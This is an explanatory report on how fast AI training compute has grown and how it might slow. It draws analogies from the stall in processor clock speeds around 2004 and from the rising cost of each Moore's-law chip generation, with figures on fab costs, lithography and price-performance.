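# Past slowdowns in chips, energy and infrastructure as analogies for the growth of AI compute

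## How growth in AI compute is measured and what counts as a slowdown

Developers train AI models by running a very large number of simple calculations on specialised chips. For the leading models, that number has grown several-fold a year for more than a decade, and anyone forecasting what AI will be able to do in five or ten years has to estimate how long the growth will last. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a regularly updated set of figures from a nonprofit research institute, current trends are likely to continue through 2030. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), growth would slow substantially if the companies paying for it failed to earn a return and cut their investment. Other technologies and infrastructure, including processor speeds, electricity supply, nuclear power and the railways, have grown fast for decades and then slowed or stopped.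 What can we learn from those cases about how long AI compute can keep growing?

*Compute* means computing power used for AI, and the term covers two quantities. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train one model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single arithmetic step). Compute capacity is the number of operations per second that installed chips can perform, and it relates to training compute roughly as kilowatts relate to kilowatt-hours. Analysts often express capacity as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* bases this conversion on each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations.

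Epoch AI puts AlexNet, an image-recognition network of 2012, at 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and GPT-3, the language model that the company OpenAI published in May 2020, at 3.1 × 10²³. That is a rise of about 660,000-fold in under eight years, or nearly 6x a year. The yearly multiplier is the growth factor, g, and the doubling time follows from it:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln g

A quantity that grows 2.5x a year doubles in about 9 months, and one that grows 1.4x a year doubles in about 25. Doubling times that look close can mean very different annual growth. A quantity that doubles every 3.4 months grows about 11.5x a year, while one that doubles every 6 months grows 4x.

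### The measured history

Until about 2010, training compute grew roughly in line with Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimates a doubling time of 21 months, or growth of 1.5x a year, from a trend fitted to 19 models from 1952 to 2010. *AI and compute* (OpenAI, 2018) estimates a doubling time of about two years from 1959 to 2012. Investment in AI went through booms and busts in those decades, but OpenAI's researchers found almost no sign of them in the compute trend, though their data left out expert systems, which attracted substantial investment at the time.

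Growth in AI training compute sped up from 2012. OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, increasing more than 300,000-fold in total. Better chips contributed, but the main cause was that researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. OpenAI expected cost and physics to limit the trend eventually, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that this would happen soon.

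Growth did not stay at that rate. In a 2021 analysis cited by Sevilla and colleagues, Alex Lyzhov argued that it had stalled, because GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, had taken only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system of 2017. A doubling every 3.4 months would have given a factor of almost 600. The apparent stall depended heavily on AlphaGo Zero, which was unusual because most of its compute went into simulated games that generated its training data. Epoch AI noted this when it excluded the system as an outlier from an analysis of models up to May 2024. Epoch AI's table of models since 2010 lists AlphaGo Zero's training compute as 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a five-hundredth of GPT-3's, but that figure probably leaves out the games.

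Sevilla and colleagues traced both OpenAI's result and Lyzhov's to small samples and the assumption of a single trend. They collected 123 systems and saw two trends after 2010. The compute used for ordinary models doubled every 5.7 months from 2010 to 2022. A separate group of very large models appeared in late 2015. These used about a hundred times as much compute, and the amount doubled every 9.9 months. A single line from the small models of 2012 to the very large ones of 2017 is too steep, and one that starts among the very large models is too flat. The division is open to doubt, because Sevilla and colleagues picked out the large models by intuition and justified the choice afterwards. Only 16 models went into the estimate for the large models, and their slower growth may be noise.

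Using three times as much data, Epoch AI later found that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1x a year between 2010 and May 2024 (90% interval 3.7x to 4.6x). For frontier models, those among the ten largest when released, it found that growth slowed around 2018 to 4.2x a year, compared with 6.9x a year over the period from 2010 to June 2020. If the AlphaGo systems stay in the data, the rate after 2018 drops to 3.3x, so the size of the slowdown is much less certain than its existence. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early deep-learning experiments were small relative to what the available chips could handle, so developers could scale up quickly until their runs passed about 10²² FLOP, when they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware.

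Epoch AI recommended 4x to 5x a year as an overall estimate of growth in training compute. Its latest figure, for frontier language models since 2020, is 5x a year, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The most recent part of the trend is also the least well documented. The United Nations University notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times for several of their most resource-intensive systems, so outsiders have to estimate the compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cautions that the underlying dataset is a manual selection of notable models, so it does not cover every model. A slowdown that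 began in 2025 might well not show in the trend yet.

Training compute covers only the final training run, so it can fall even as a developer spends more on compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5, while its spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

### Training compute as a product of four factors

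A training run's total compute is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's peak speed, the fraction of that peak achieved and the running time. OpenAI applied this method to AlexNet, which trained on two graphics chips for five to six days. Each chip could perform at most 1.58 × 10¹² operations per second, and OpenAI assumed that the run achieved a third of that peak. The resulting estimate is about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A direct count of the operations in the network gives 4.7 × 10¹⁷, so the method is accurate enough for trends that span many powers of ten.

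The number of chips times the speed of each chip equals the money spent on them times what a dollar buys. With that substitution the formula becomes:

training compute = money spent on the hardware used × price-performance × length of the run × utilisation

Price-performance is the number of operations per second that one dollar of hardware buys, and utilisation is the share of the hardware's peak speed that a training run achieves. Since the factors multiply, their growth factors do too, and growth in one can slow while growth in the others continues.

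Epoch AI has split the growth in training compute since 2018 into separate factors. The number of chips per training run grew about 1.7x a year, the length of each run 1.5x and the speed of each chip 1.4x. Utilisation may have added 1.1x, though only 22 models had usable data on it. The three main factors multiply to about 3.6x a year, a little less than the 4.2x Epoch AI measured directly, because different models lack data for different factors.

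A rough calculation with newer figures suggests that growth in compute depends heavily on rising spending. Epoch AI's dashboard shows training costs rising 3.5x a year and chip performance per dollar rising 1.49x a year, which together account for the 5x annual growth in compute. If training costs are calculated as though the hardware were rented, part of their increase comes from longer runs. Epoch AI estimates that runs have lengthened by 1.4x a year since 2020, so spending on the hardware itself would be growing about 2.5x a year.

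Run length is the factor with the clearest limit. Chips and algorithms improve while a run is under way, so a developer who starts later with better ones can overtake a very long run. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months stop being worthwhile, and that frontier developers will reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If nothing else changed, growth in training compute would then fall from 5x to about 3.6x a year. Developers could make up the difference by spending more to add chips faster. If hardware spending also stopped growing, only improvements in price-performance would remain, and training compute would grow about 1.5x a year, close to its pace before 2010.

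### Slowdown, stall and bust

People use "slowdown" for several different events. In the strict sense, a slowdown means the growth factor falls but stays above 1, so the quantity keeps rising. In a stall, the quantity stops rising. In a bust, yearly additions fall sharply, usually with bankruptcies or cancelled projects.

Even the mildest of these slowdowns has a large effect on a forecast. Over five years, training compute grows by a factor of about 15,600 at 6.9x a year and 1,300 at 4.2x. A forecaster who had extended the older frontier trend past the 2018 break would have overestimated training compute by a factor of 12 after five years, even though models were still getting much larger every year.

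A slowdown can also be hard to tell from a pause. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You found in an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023 by Epoch AI's estimate. Growth may have slowed further since then, but the signs are not statistically significant and may reflect only a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Price-performance also moves in jumps as buyers adopt new generations. It was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled with the move to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

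Those sales are additions to the stock, which is everything sold so far and still running. The stock's growth rate can drop steeply even while sales stay at their record level. Suppose additions have grown 2.5x a year for a long time and the latest year's additions are 1. Earlier years contributed 0.4, 0.16 and so on, which brings the stock to 1.67. Now suppose additions stay flat from year 1 onwards.

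| Year | Additions | Stock at the end of the year | Growth factor of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.67 | 2.5x |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.67 | 1.6x |
| 2 | 1.00 | 3.67 | 1.4x |
| 3 | 1.00 | 4.67 | 1.3x |
| 4 | 1.00 | 5.67 | 1.2x |

No supplier in this example has had a bad year, and the industry ships as much computing power in year 4 as it ever has. But the stock of computing power available to users grows more slowly. At its initial growth rate, the stock would double in 9 months, but at the year 2 rate, doubling would take about 26 months.

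The table leaves out the retirement of old chips. Epoch AI does not explicitly count retirements in its sales estimates either, and notes that AI hardware generally lasts several years. If every chip lasted exactly five years, the stock would stop rising after five years of flat sales, at about three times its initial size.

Flat spending slows growth less than flat additions do, since a constant budget buys more computing power each year. With price-performance improving 1.49x a year, the annual growth factor of the stock would fall from 2.5x to 1.9x, then 1.7x and 1.6x, and approach 1.49x. Epoch AI argues on this basis that flat capital expenditure could still enlarge the stock for years. Even in a bust that cut additions by 80 per cent in a single year, enough to ruin many suppliers, the stock in the example would still grow by 12 per cent.

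The earlier cases differ in which of these quantities they describe. The length of a railway network and the generating capacity of a grid are stocks, like the world's installed AI chips. The speed of the fastest processor, the size of the largest airliner and the training compute of the largest model are records, each set by a single product. Record training compute can grow faster than the stock of chips for a while if one developer uses a larger share of the chips or runs them for longer, but both the share and the running time are limited. Six mechanisms slowed or ended growth in the earlier cases: a physical limit, a rising cost for each further step, demand that failed to appear, lengthening construction times, investment that outran revenue, and the lack of a buyer for the next, bigger version.

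## Clock speeds: how smaller transistors stopped making processors faster

A processor carries out its instructions in time with a clock, and its clock speed is the number of ticks per second. From 1978 to 2003, the clock speeds of leading processors rose about 640-fold, from 5 megahertz to 3.2 gigahertz. Each generation of chips had smaller transistors, the electronic switches that make up a circuit, and smaller transistors switched faster. Then clock speeds stalled, although transistors kept shrinking. The voltage had reached a physical limit on how far it could fall, and without lower voltages, faster chips produced too much heat.

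### The scaling rules of 1974

In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) worked out how to shrink a transistor so that it still worked properly. An engineer divides all voltages and all dimensions, including the thickness of the insulating layer, by a factor κ. The concentration of the impurities that control how the silicon conducts rises by a factor of κ. The electric field inside the transistor, which is voltage divided by distance, then stays the same. Electrons move as fast as before but travel a shorter distance, so the circuit switches κ times as fast.

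The current also falls by a factor of κ. Power is voltage times current, so each circuit uses 1/κ² as much power. It also takes up 1/κ² as much area, so the power per unit of area stays constant. Dennard and colleagues concluded that manufacturers could put many more circuits on a chip without making it harder to cool. They tested the rules on transistors with insulating layers 100 and 20 nanometres thick, a κ of 5. When they plotted the small transistors' measurements with the voltage and current scales reduced by a factor of five, the two sets of curves looked much alike.

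The same result follows from the formula for dynamic power, which is the power a chip uses to switch its transistors:

dynamic power ∝ capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Capacitance here is the charge per volt that a transistor and its wires take up when they switch. The formula appears in *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis*, the opening chapter of the textbook *Computer Architecture* by Hennessy, Patterson and Kozyrakis (2025). A new generation of chips typically shrank dimensions by a factor of about 1.4, which doubled the number of transistors in a given area. The table shows how this affects power, first with voltage falling as Dennard's rules require and then with voltage fixed.

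| Change over one generation | Voltage falls by 1.4 | Voltage fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per transistor | 0.71x | 0.71x |
| Voltage squared | 0.51x | 1x |
| Frequency | 1.4x | 1.4x |
| Power per transistor | 0.51x | 1x |
| Transistors per unit of area | 1.96x | 1.96x |
| Power per unit of area | 1x | 1.96x |

If the voltage stays fixed, a chip produces about four times as much heat per square millimetre after two generations of smaller transistors, as Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006) also calculated in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*.

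Chips departed from Dennard's rules well before 2004. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) reports that designers kept the supply at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s. They could do this because they had switched to CMOS, a type of circuit that used about a tenth of the power of its predecessor. After that, they lowered the voltage roughly in step with transistor size. Power density still rose 30-fold, mainly because designers doubled clock speeds with each generation, when Dennard's rules would have increased them only 1.4-fold.

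The other factor of 1.4 came from cutting instructions into shorter steps, so that less work had to fit into each tick. In *ITRS-2001 Overview*, a presentation of the semiconductor industry's shared roadmap, Kahng (2002) warned that this source of speed was running out too. Each step needs some minimum of useful logic, and the circuits that separate the steps also take time.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

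A transistor switches on when the voltage on its control electrode passes a threshold. Below the threshold it should block all current, but a few electrons always have enough thermal energy to get across. This leakage rises exponentially as the threshold falls. According to Dennard, Cai and Kumar, it rises tenfold for each drop of about 100 millivolts, so lowering the threshold by 200 millivolts would multiply it by about 100.

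Temperature sets the steepness of that relationship, and shrinking the transistor does not change it. In 1974, Dennard and colleagues identified this as the one area in which their devices failed to scale. Cooling the chip by the same factor κ would have restored the pattern in theory, but it would have upset the other scaling relations, and ordinary computers have to work at room temperature. The problem was not urgent then, because a conventional transistor had a threshold of about 2 volts. By 2001, the threshold in high-performance chips was down to 0.19 volts, according to Kahng's presentation.

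Lowering only the supply voltage would have slowed transistors, because their speed depends on the gap between the supply and threshold voltages. Horowitz and colleagues describe a trade-off between switching energy and leakage, in which total power is lowest when leakage is about 30 per cent of active power. High-performance chips had reached that point by the 90-nanometre generation, with supplies of 1 to 1.2 volts, so lowering both voltages further would have raised the total power needed for a given speed. By then the insulating layer was also only a few atoms thick, and current had begun to leak through it.

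Under the formula, a manufacturer that doubles the number of transistors at the same voltage must slow the clock by a factor of 1.4 to keep power density constant. The number of switching events per second in a given area then grows 1.4x per generation. Under Dennard's rules it had grown 2.7x, because there were twice as many transistors, each running 1.4 times as fast. Computing work per watt could therefore keep improving, at a much lower rate, but there was almost no room to raise clock speeds.

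### The stall of 2004

Semiconductor Digest reported on 7 May 2004 that Intel had dropped its next Pentium 4 design, Tejas, and a related server chip, Jayhawk. Intel would focus on chips with two processors, or cores, which it expected to ship in 2005. According to R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors*, Intel brought the dual-core designs forward by 12 to 18 months, apparently because of problems with high-frequency chips made in its 90-nanometre process and with the power they used.

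Intel denied to IT World Canada that engineering difficulties had caused the decision, and said that moving to dual-core chips sooner made more business sense. Both explanations could be true, since a chip that runs too hot is also a poor product. Intel was not the only company facing the problem. Bernard Meyerson, a chief technologist at IBM, said that "classical scaling is dead", in a report summarised in The Kurzweil Library's *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall*.

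Hennessy and colleagues have tracked the fastest processors since 1978 on a standard set of programs. Their figures allow a comparison between clock speed and the speed at which a single program runs:

| Period | Growth in single-program performance, per year | Doubling time | Growth in clock speed, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–1986 | 25% | 3.1 years | under 15% |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years | almost 40% |
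| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years | about 0% |
| 2011–2015 | 12% | 6.1 years | about 0% |
| 2015 onwards | 9% | 8.0 years | about 0% |

Clock speed stalled, but single-program performance kept rising, though more slowly, because designers still found ways to get more work out of each clock cycle. The leading chips of 2003 and 2022 had the same base speed, 3.2 gigahertz, though the 2022 chip could run at 5.1 gigahertz in short bursts. At the rates in the table, single-program performance rose about 15-fold between 2003 and 2022. At 52 per cent a year, it would have risen about 2,850-fold.

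The later rows are less certain. Since 2007 the fastest results have come from software that automatically spreads a program over several cores, so the figures probably overstate how much a single core has improved. The last row has also changed a good deal between editions. In the 2019 edition of *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis*, growth since 2015 was 3.5 per cent a year, which would double performance in 20 years.

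### How far engineers saw it coming

The trend in clock speeds showed no sign of a coming stall. Top-performing processors went from 1 gigahertz in 2000 to 3.2 gigahertz in 2003, a rise of 47 per cent a year, which was faster than the average of the previous decade and a half.

Chip designers had other warnings. In the 2000 conference paper *Clock Rate versus IPC*, Agarwal, Hrishikesh and colleagues argued that clock improvements were diminishing and that wires were not speeding up along with transistors. A review on the forum LessWrong, *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, cites a 1995 paper by Davari, Dennard and Shahidi, which concluded that leakage would not be much of a problem until 2004. The review also quotes the 2001 industry roadmap on a "Red Brick Wall", a set of problems with no known solutions that manufacturers might reach as early as 2003.

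Yet that roadmap still forecast rising clock speeds, which Kahng's tables put at 6.7 gigahertz in 2007, 11.5 in 2010 and 28.8 in 2016. Its designers had stopped expecting speeds to double with every generation and instead expected them to double about every three years until 2010, then every five years. But speeds stalled, and the leading processor of 2010 ran at 3.3 gigahertz, less than a third of the projected speed.

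The projections also included a fall in supply voltage from 1.2 volts in 2001 to 0.4 volts in 2016, and a thousandfold rise in leakage. In practice, the voltage stayed just under 1 volt. Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* quotes an even more optimistic forecast from April 2002, when Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, predicted 30 gigahertz and 10 billion transistors by 2010. Chips reached that transistor count late, and Apple's M2 had 20 billion in 2022, but clock speeds never reached 30 gigahertz.

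The industry did not correct its figures until its 2007 roadmap, which cut the expected growth in clock speed to about 8 per cent a year, as *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* notes. That forecast still proved too high. The roadmap also assumed that 200 watts per chip was the most that buyers could afford to power and cool.

The roadmap's editors described these numbers as targets for suppliers and researchers rather than as predictions, so they deserve some leniency. But they complicate a popular reading of the episode. *Model Combination and Adjustment*, an essay on forecasting, presents it as a case in which reasoning about the mechanism would have beaten extrapolation, though one commenter on the essay objected that this might be hindsight. The record partly supports both views. Engineers had known the mechanism for thirty years and had a good idea of the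 date, but they had overcome many earlier obstacles, and few were willing to forecast that this one would stop them. The reviewer of the roadmaps found many warnings that scaling *might* hit a wall around 2003 to 2005, but no one who predicted that it would.

### More processors instead of faster ones

Manufacturers could still put more transistors on a chip, though each generation came to cost more. They used the extra transistors to build more cores, and the power formula explains why. In an example from Hennessy and colleagues, lowering a processor's voltage and frequency by 15 per cent each cuts its dynamic power to 61 per cent of the original. Two such processors together use about 1.2 times the power of the original and can do 1.7 times the work.

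Kahng's presentation had already listed lower frequencies and more cores as a way to save power. Dennard, Cai and Kumar calculated that, between the 65- and 32-nanometre generations, a modest cut in voltage would let manufacturers fit four times as many processors on a chip at the same total power, with each processor about 32 per cent faster.

The gain depends on dividing the work. If a share s of a program has to run in sequence, Amdahl's law gives the speed-up from n cores:

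speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

With s at 10 per cent, 16 cores run the program 6.4 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it run ten times as fast. This limit is why the change disappointed many users of ordinary software. Until 2003 they could make an old program run much faster just by buying a new computer. After that, a programmer had to rewrite the program for parallel hardware, and some programs hardly benefited.

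Graphics processors suited the new conditions better. They have many simple arithmetic units that work side by side, because a computer can calculate most of the points in an image independently. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices, which also splits into independent calculations, so AI researchers could use the same hardware, as the builders of AlexNet did in 2012.

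Chips designed for AI go further in the same direction. According to Hennessy and colleagues, a specialised processor can have 10 to 1,000 times as many arithmetic units as a general-purpose one. It saves the energy needed to run them by using shorter numbers and fetching data from distant memory less often. Compared with adding two 8-bit integers, adding two 32-bit floating-point numbers takes about 50 times as much energy, and reading 32 bits from main memory takes nearly 200,000 times as much. Some of these savings are available only once, because developers can shorten numbers only so far before the results get worse.

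### Serial speed and throughput in AI

Training compute and compute capacity count operations regardless of how many happen at once, so they correspond to throughput. The AI counterpart of clock speed is serial speed, which is how quickly a system completes a chain of steps that each depend on the one before.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its layers have to run in order for each token. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* works out the delays for Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip that runs at up to 1.41 gigahertz. Any matrix multiplication takes at least about 4.5 microseconds, and one that makes good use of the chip takes at least about 100. A typical model might have 100 layers with two or more of these multiplications in each. A token would then take at least 0.9 milliseconds, which limits the model to roughly 1,100 tokens a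 second. With good use of the chip, a token would take at least 20 milliseconds, which limits the model to roughly 50 a second. A company can serve more users by adding chips, but that alone does not make a single answer arrive sooner.

Training is also partly serial, because each update to the model's parameters starts from the result of the last. More chips can process more data per update, but the time per update and the length of the run limit the number of updates.

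A stall in serial speed would therefore matter for some uses of AI but still leave room for compute to grow. The A100 runs at less than half the clock speed of a leading processor from 2003. Training compute rose 660,000-fold from AlexNet to GPT-3, all of it after clock speeds had stopped rising, so clock speed was a poor measure of progress in computing.

The same mistake is easy to make with other components. According to a 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk, peak memory speed had grown 30-fold in twenty years, while peak processor speed had grown 90,000-fold. By the essay's calculation, compute for the largest models could grow only threefold by 2030 if memory remained the bottleneck. At the measured trend of 5x a year, training compute grows that much in about eight months. The essay also listed possible solutions, including stacked memory and algorithms that fetch data less often. In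 addition, each added chip has its own memory, so total bandwidth rises with the number of chips.

Parallel computing increases electricity use. The first microprocessors used less than a watt, and Intel's 80386 of the 1980s used about 2 watts. By the time clock speeds stalled, heat had become an economic problem. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) explains that chips used so much power that further increases made little commercial sense. Hennessy and colleagues report that a recent server processor uses 270 watts, close to the limit for air cooling, and that new chips from Intel and Nvidia use nearly 1,000 watts and need liquid cooling.

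The limit on power per chip depends partly on the buyer, because AI companies will pay for cooling that desktop users would not. They have used the extra power to run more arithmetic units, which adds more computing capacity than a faster clock would. If voltage has to rise in proportion to frequency, power rises with the cube of the clock speed, so ten times the power makes the clock only 2.2 times as fast. The same power can run ten times as many units at the original speed.

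Power per rack, the cabinet in which data centres mount their servers, has risen just as steeply. Nvidia sells its Blackwell chips in racks of 72. At about 1,000 watts each, the chips in a rack draw about 72 kilowatts, not counting networking and other equipment. The same number of 270-watt processors would draw about 19 kilowatts.

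## Moore's law: how each chip generation came to cost more

Clock speeds stalled around 2004, but manufacturers kept fitting more transistors onto each chip, which is the trend Moore's law describes. That trend continues, but it has slowed, mainly for economic reasons. Each generation of chips needs more research and a more expensive factory than the one before.

Moore's law began as an observation about cost. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Gordon Moore (1965), then head of research at the chip company Fairchild Semiconductor and later a co-founder of Intel, asked how many components a manufacturer should put on one chip to make each component as cheap as possible. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them. It also makes a fatal defect more likely, so beyond some number the cost per component rises again. The number that minimized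 cost per component was 50 in 1965 and had been doubling every year. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore based this trend line on five points from 1959 to 1964. Extended to 1975, the line reached 65,000 components.

People now use "Moore's law" for density, for cost per transistor and for performance. The first two are linked by a simple formula, in which yield is the share of chips that work:

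cost per transistor = cost of processed silicon per mm² ÷ (transistors per mm² × yield)

Each new process node, or generation of manufacturing, typically halved the area of a transistor. Even if processed silicon became 20 per cent more expensive per unit area, each transistor cost 40 per cent less.

The three trends slowed at different times. Single-program performance grew more slowly after 2003, as did clock speeds. Cost per transistor may have stopped falling around 2011. Transistor density doubled roughly every two years until about 2014.

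Growth in the number of components per chip had already slowed once by then. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the 65,000-fold growth since 1959 into three factors. Larger chips contributed about 20x and finer lines about 32x. The remaining 100x came from designs that used less of the chip's surface for wiring and gaps between components. By 1975 the best designs wasted so little space that Moore expected at most another factor of four from this source. He therefore predicted that the doubling time would lengthen from one year to two by the end of the decade, which would reduce growth over ten years from about a thousandfold to 32-fold.

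### Why each node costs more

Manufacturers print circuits by shining light through a patterned plate (a mask) onto a silicon disc (a wafer). When lines are too fine to print in one exposure, manufacturers have to split them between two or more masks. The wafer then goes through the machines several times for a single layer, so a factory needs more machines to produce the same number of wafers.

Masks have become much more expensive too. Estimates by the firm IC Knowledge, in SemiWiki's *Lithovision 2020* (2020), show what this does to the cost of a small production run:

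| Process node | Cost of a set of masks | Cost per wafer in a run of 100, relative to a run of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 nm | $43,000 | 1.4x |
| 90 nm | $165,000 | 2.0x |
| 28 nm | $1.2 million | 5.0x |
| 7 nm | $10.5 million | 18x |

A company that needs only a few thousand chips has good reason to stay on an older node, which leaves fewer buyers to pay for the newest one.

Factory costs have also risen. Intel's Fab 32 in Arizona, which opened in 2007 to make 45-nanometre chips, cost about $3 billion. The consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS) estimates that a factory that can process 50,000 wafers a month costs about $20 billion for 3-nanometre chips and $28 billion for 2-nanometre chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab*. A single lithography machine can cost about $200 million, as Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting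 cheaper to make* reports.

*Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) gives similar figures for TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips for other firms. The same capacity costs $16 billion at TSMC's 5-nanometre node, N5, and $28 billion to $30 billion at N2 and its successor, A16. Part of the increase comes from changes to the transistor and its power supply. Manufacturers could reuse 60 to 70 per cent of their equipment at the last major transition, but they can reuse much less at the newest nodes.

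Few companies can spend that much. More than twenty had factories for the 130-nanometre generation of the early 2000s. GlobalFoundries, one of the largest, stopped developing its 7-nanometre process in 2018, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel now compete at the leading edge, though the Japanese start-up Rapidus is trying to join them. Yet Patel and Koch (2024) found in *Clash of the Foundries* that TSMC was making all the noteworthy leading-edge processors, including Intel's.

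Research has become more expensive as well. Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. An earlier version of the study put the decline in research productivity at 6.8 per cent a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), so the industry had to increase its research effort by about 7 per cent a year to keep density growing at the same rate.

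A comment in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* argues that an 18-fold increase in researchers should surprise nobody. After some 25 doublings, chips were more than 30 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, and there is no reason why the next doubling should take the same effort as the first. On average, each doubling took only about 12 per cent more researchers than the last. This is a fair criticism of the word "harder", but it does not change the forecast, because exponential growth in density depended on exponential growth in research, which chip sales had to pay for.

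### EUV, 450 mm wafers and Intel's 10-nanometre node

Chipmakers expected extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography to spare them the repeated exposures. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the light they were using, so it can print much finer lines in one pass. But air and glass absorb it, so the machines have to work in a vacuum with mirrors instead of lenses, and for years the light source was too weak to process wafers at a useful rate. In the early 2000s the industry hoped to use EUV before 2010, but volume production began only around 2019. Manufacturers relied on multiple exposures in the meantime. The delay made chips more expensive, but density kept rising.

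Larger wafers offered another way to save money, because many steps cost about the same whatever the size of the wafer. Going from 300 to 450 millimetres would have increased the area 2.25-fold. Intel, Samsung and TSMC announced in 2008 that they aimed for pilot production in 2012. Equipment makers would have had to redesign nearly all their machines for a handful of customers, who would then have needed fewer machines. ASML, the Dutch company that builds the most advanced lithography machines, suspended its 450 mm work in 2013, and the joint programme later wound down without a production line. It ended because the companies that would have paid for the change expected too little from it, not because of a physical limit.

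Intel's 10-nanometre node suffered directly from the lack of EUV. SemiWiki reported that Intel had publicly said EUV would come too late for the node. Intel had planned the node for 2016, two years after its 14-nanometre chips, and aimed to raise density 2.7-fold using multiple exposures. But too many of the chips were defective, and volume shipments began only in 2019, by which time TSMC had overtaken Intel.

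During the delay, Intel admitted that "the time between nodes has lengthened", according to the supercomputing site TOP500. Intel also pointed out that its steps had become larger, with a 2.5-fold increase in density from 22 to 14 nanometres. But a 2.7-fold increase over five years did not make up for the longer wait, since it works out to about 1.22x a year, well below the 1.41x a year of a two-year doubling.

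### Is cost per transistor still falling?

Manufacturers keep their wafer costs secret, so outsiders have to model them, and their results differ. In the IBS series that Asterisk reproduced, cost per transistor stopped falling with the 28-nanometre node in 2011, then rose, and by 3 nanometres was back to a level last seen around 2005. Or-Bach, who heads the chip company MonolithIC 3D, argued in 2014 that 28 nanometres was the turning point. He also reports that Milind Shah of Google told a 2023 conference that the cost had been flat since that node. Or-Bach's company develops stacked chips as an alternative to smaller transistors, so he has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

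Intel had an interest in showing that cost per transistor was still falling, and it published a chart in which that cost fell in a straight line from 65 to 10 nanometres. SemiWiki found this hard to believe, because the 10-nanometre node needed many double exposures, while the 65-nanometre node needed none. The consultancy IBS projected in 2012 that costs would rise at 20 and 16/14 nanometres, but Jones (2015), writing for IBS in *10nm Chips Promise Lower Costs*, said that the 10-nanometre node would again bring large benefits.

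The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that TSMC's first 3-nanometre process was about 56 per cent denser and cost about 35 per cent more, or roughly 15 per cent more transistors per dollar. The firm called this the weakest improvement of any major process in over 50 years. Bajarin finds that the cost per transistor was nearly flat for several nodes and is now rising, from about $5.40 per billion transistors at N5 to about $11 at A16 for a large AI chip. He is more confident in the direction than in the exact figures, which come from a proprietary model.

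The outside estimates differ on whether the cost is still falling slightly, flat or rising, but none shows a decline close to the earlier 20 to 30 per cent a year.

Transistor density is still increasing. TSMC has its 2-nanometre process in volume production and advertises about 15 per cent more transistors per area than its improved 3-nanometre process, N3E. The 3-nanometre generation raised the density of the densest chips by about 35 per cent. Together, these gains amount to roughly 1.55x in the five years or so since the 5-nanometre node, compared with about 5.7x if density had doubled every two years.

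Growth in memory density has slowed even more. The cells of SRAM, the fast memory on the processor itself, are the same size in N3E as in the 5-nanometre generation, and the 2-nanometre generation packs them only about 20 per cent more densely. The density of DRAM, the separate main memory, now doubles about once a decade. Its manufacturers went from about 19 nanometres in 2016 to a planned 11 in the mid-2020s, often by a single nanometre at a time.

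Companies keep building new nodes, even though the transistors are hardly any cheaper, because newer transistors use less power and AI companies will pay for that. Bajarin argues that AI is the first market large and urgent enough to absorb the rising costs, and that without it leading-edge chipmaking might have paused or slowed drastically. If so, a fall in AI spending would slow progress in chip manufacturing.

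### Price-performance of AI chips

A dollar still buys more AI computing power every year. Epoch AI reports that performance per dollar, adjusted for inflation, grew 1.49x a year for chips sold since 2023, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.36x to 1.66x. The estimate covers only twelve quarters and uses peak speeds from data sheets, and most of the growth comes from the switch to Blackwell. But a longer comparison gives the same rate. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and delivers about 200 times the performance. That is 37 times as much performance per dollar, or 1.49x a year over nine years.

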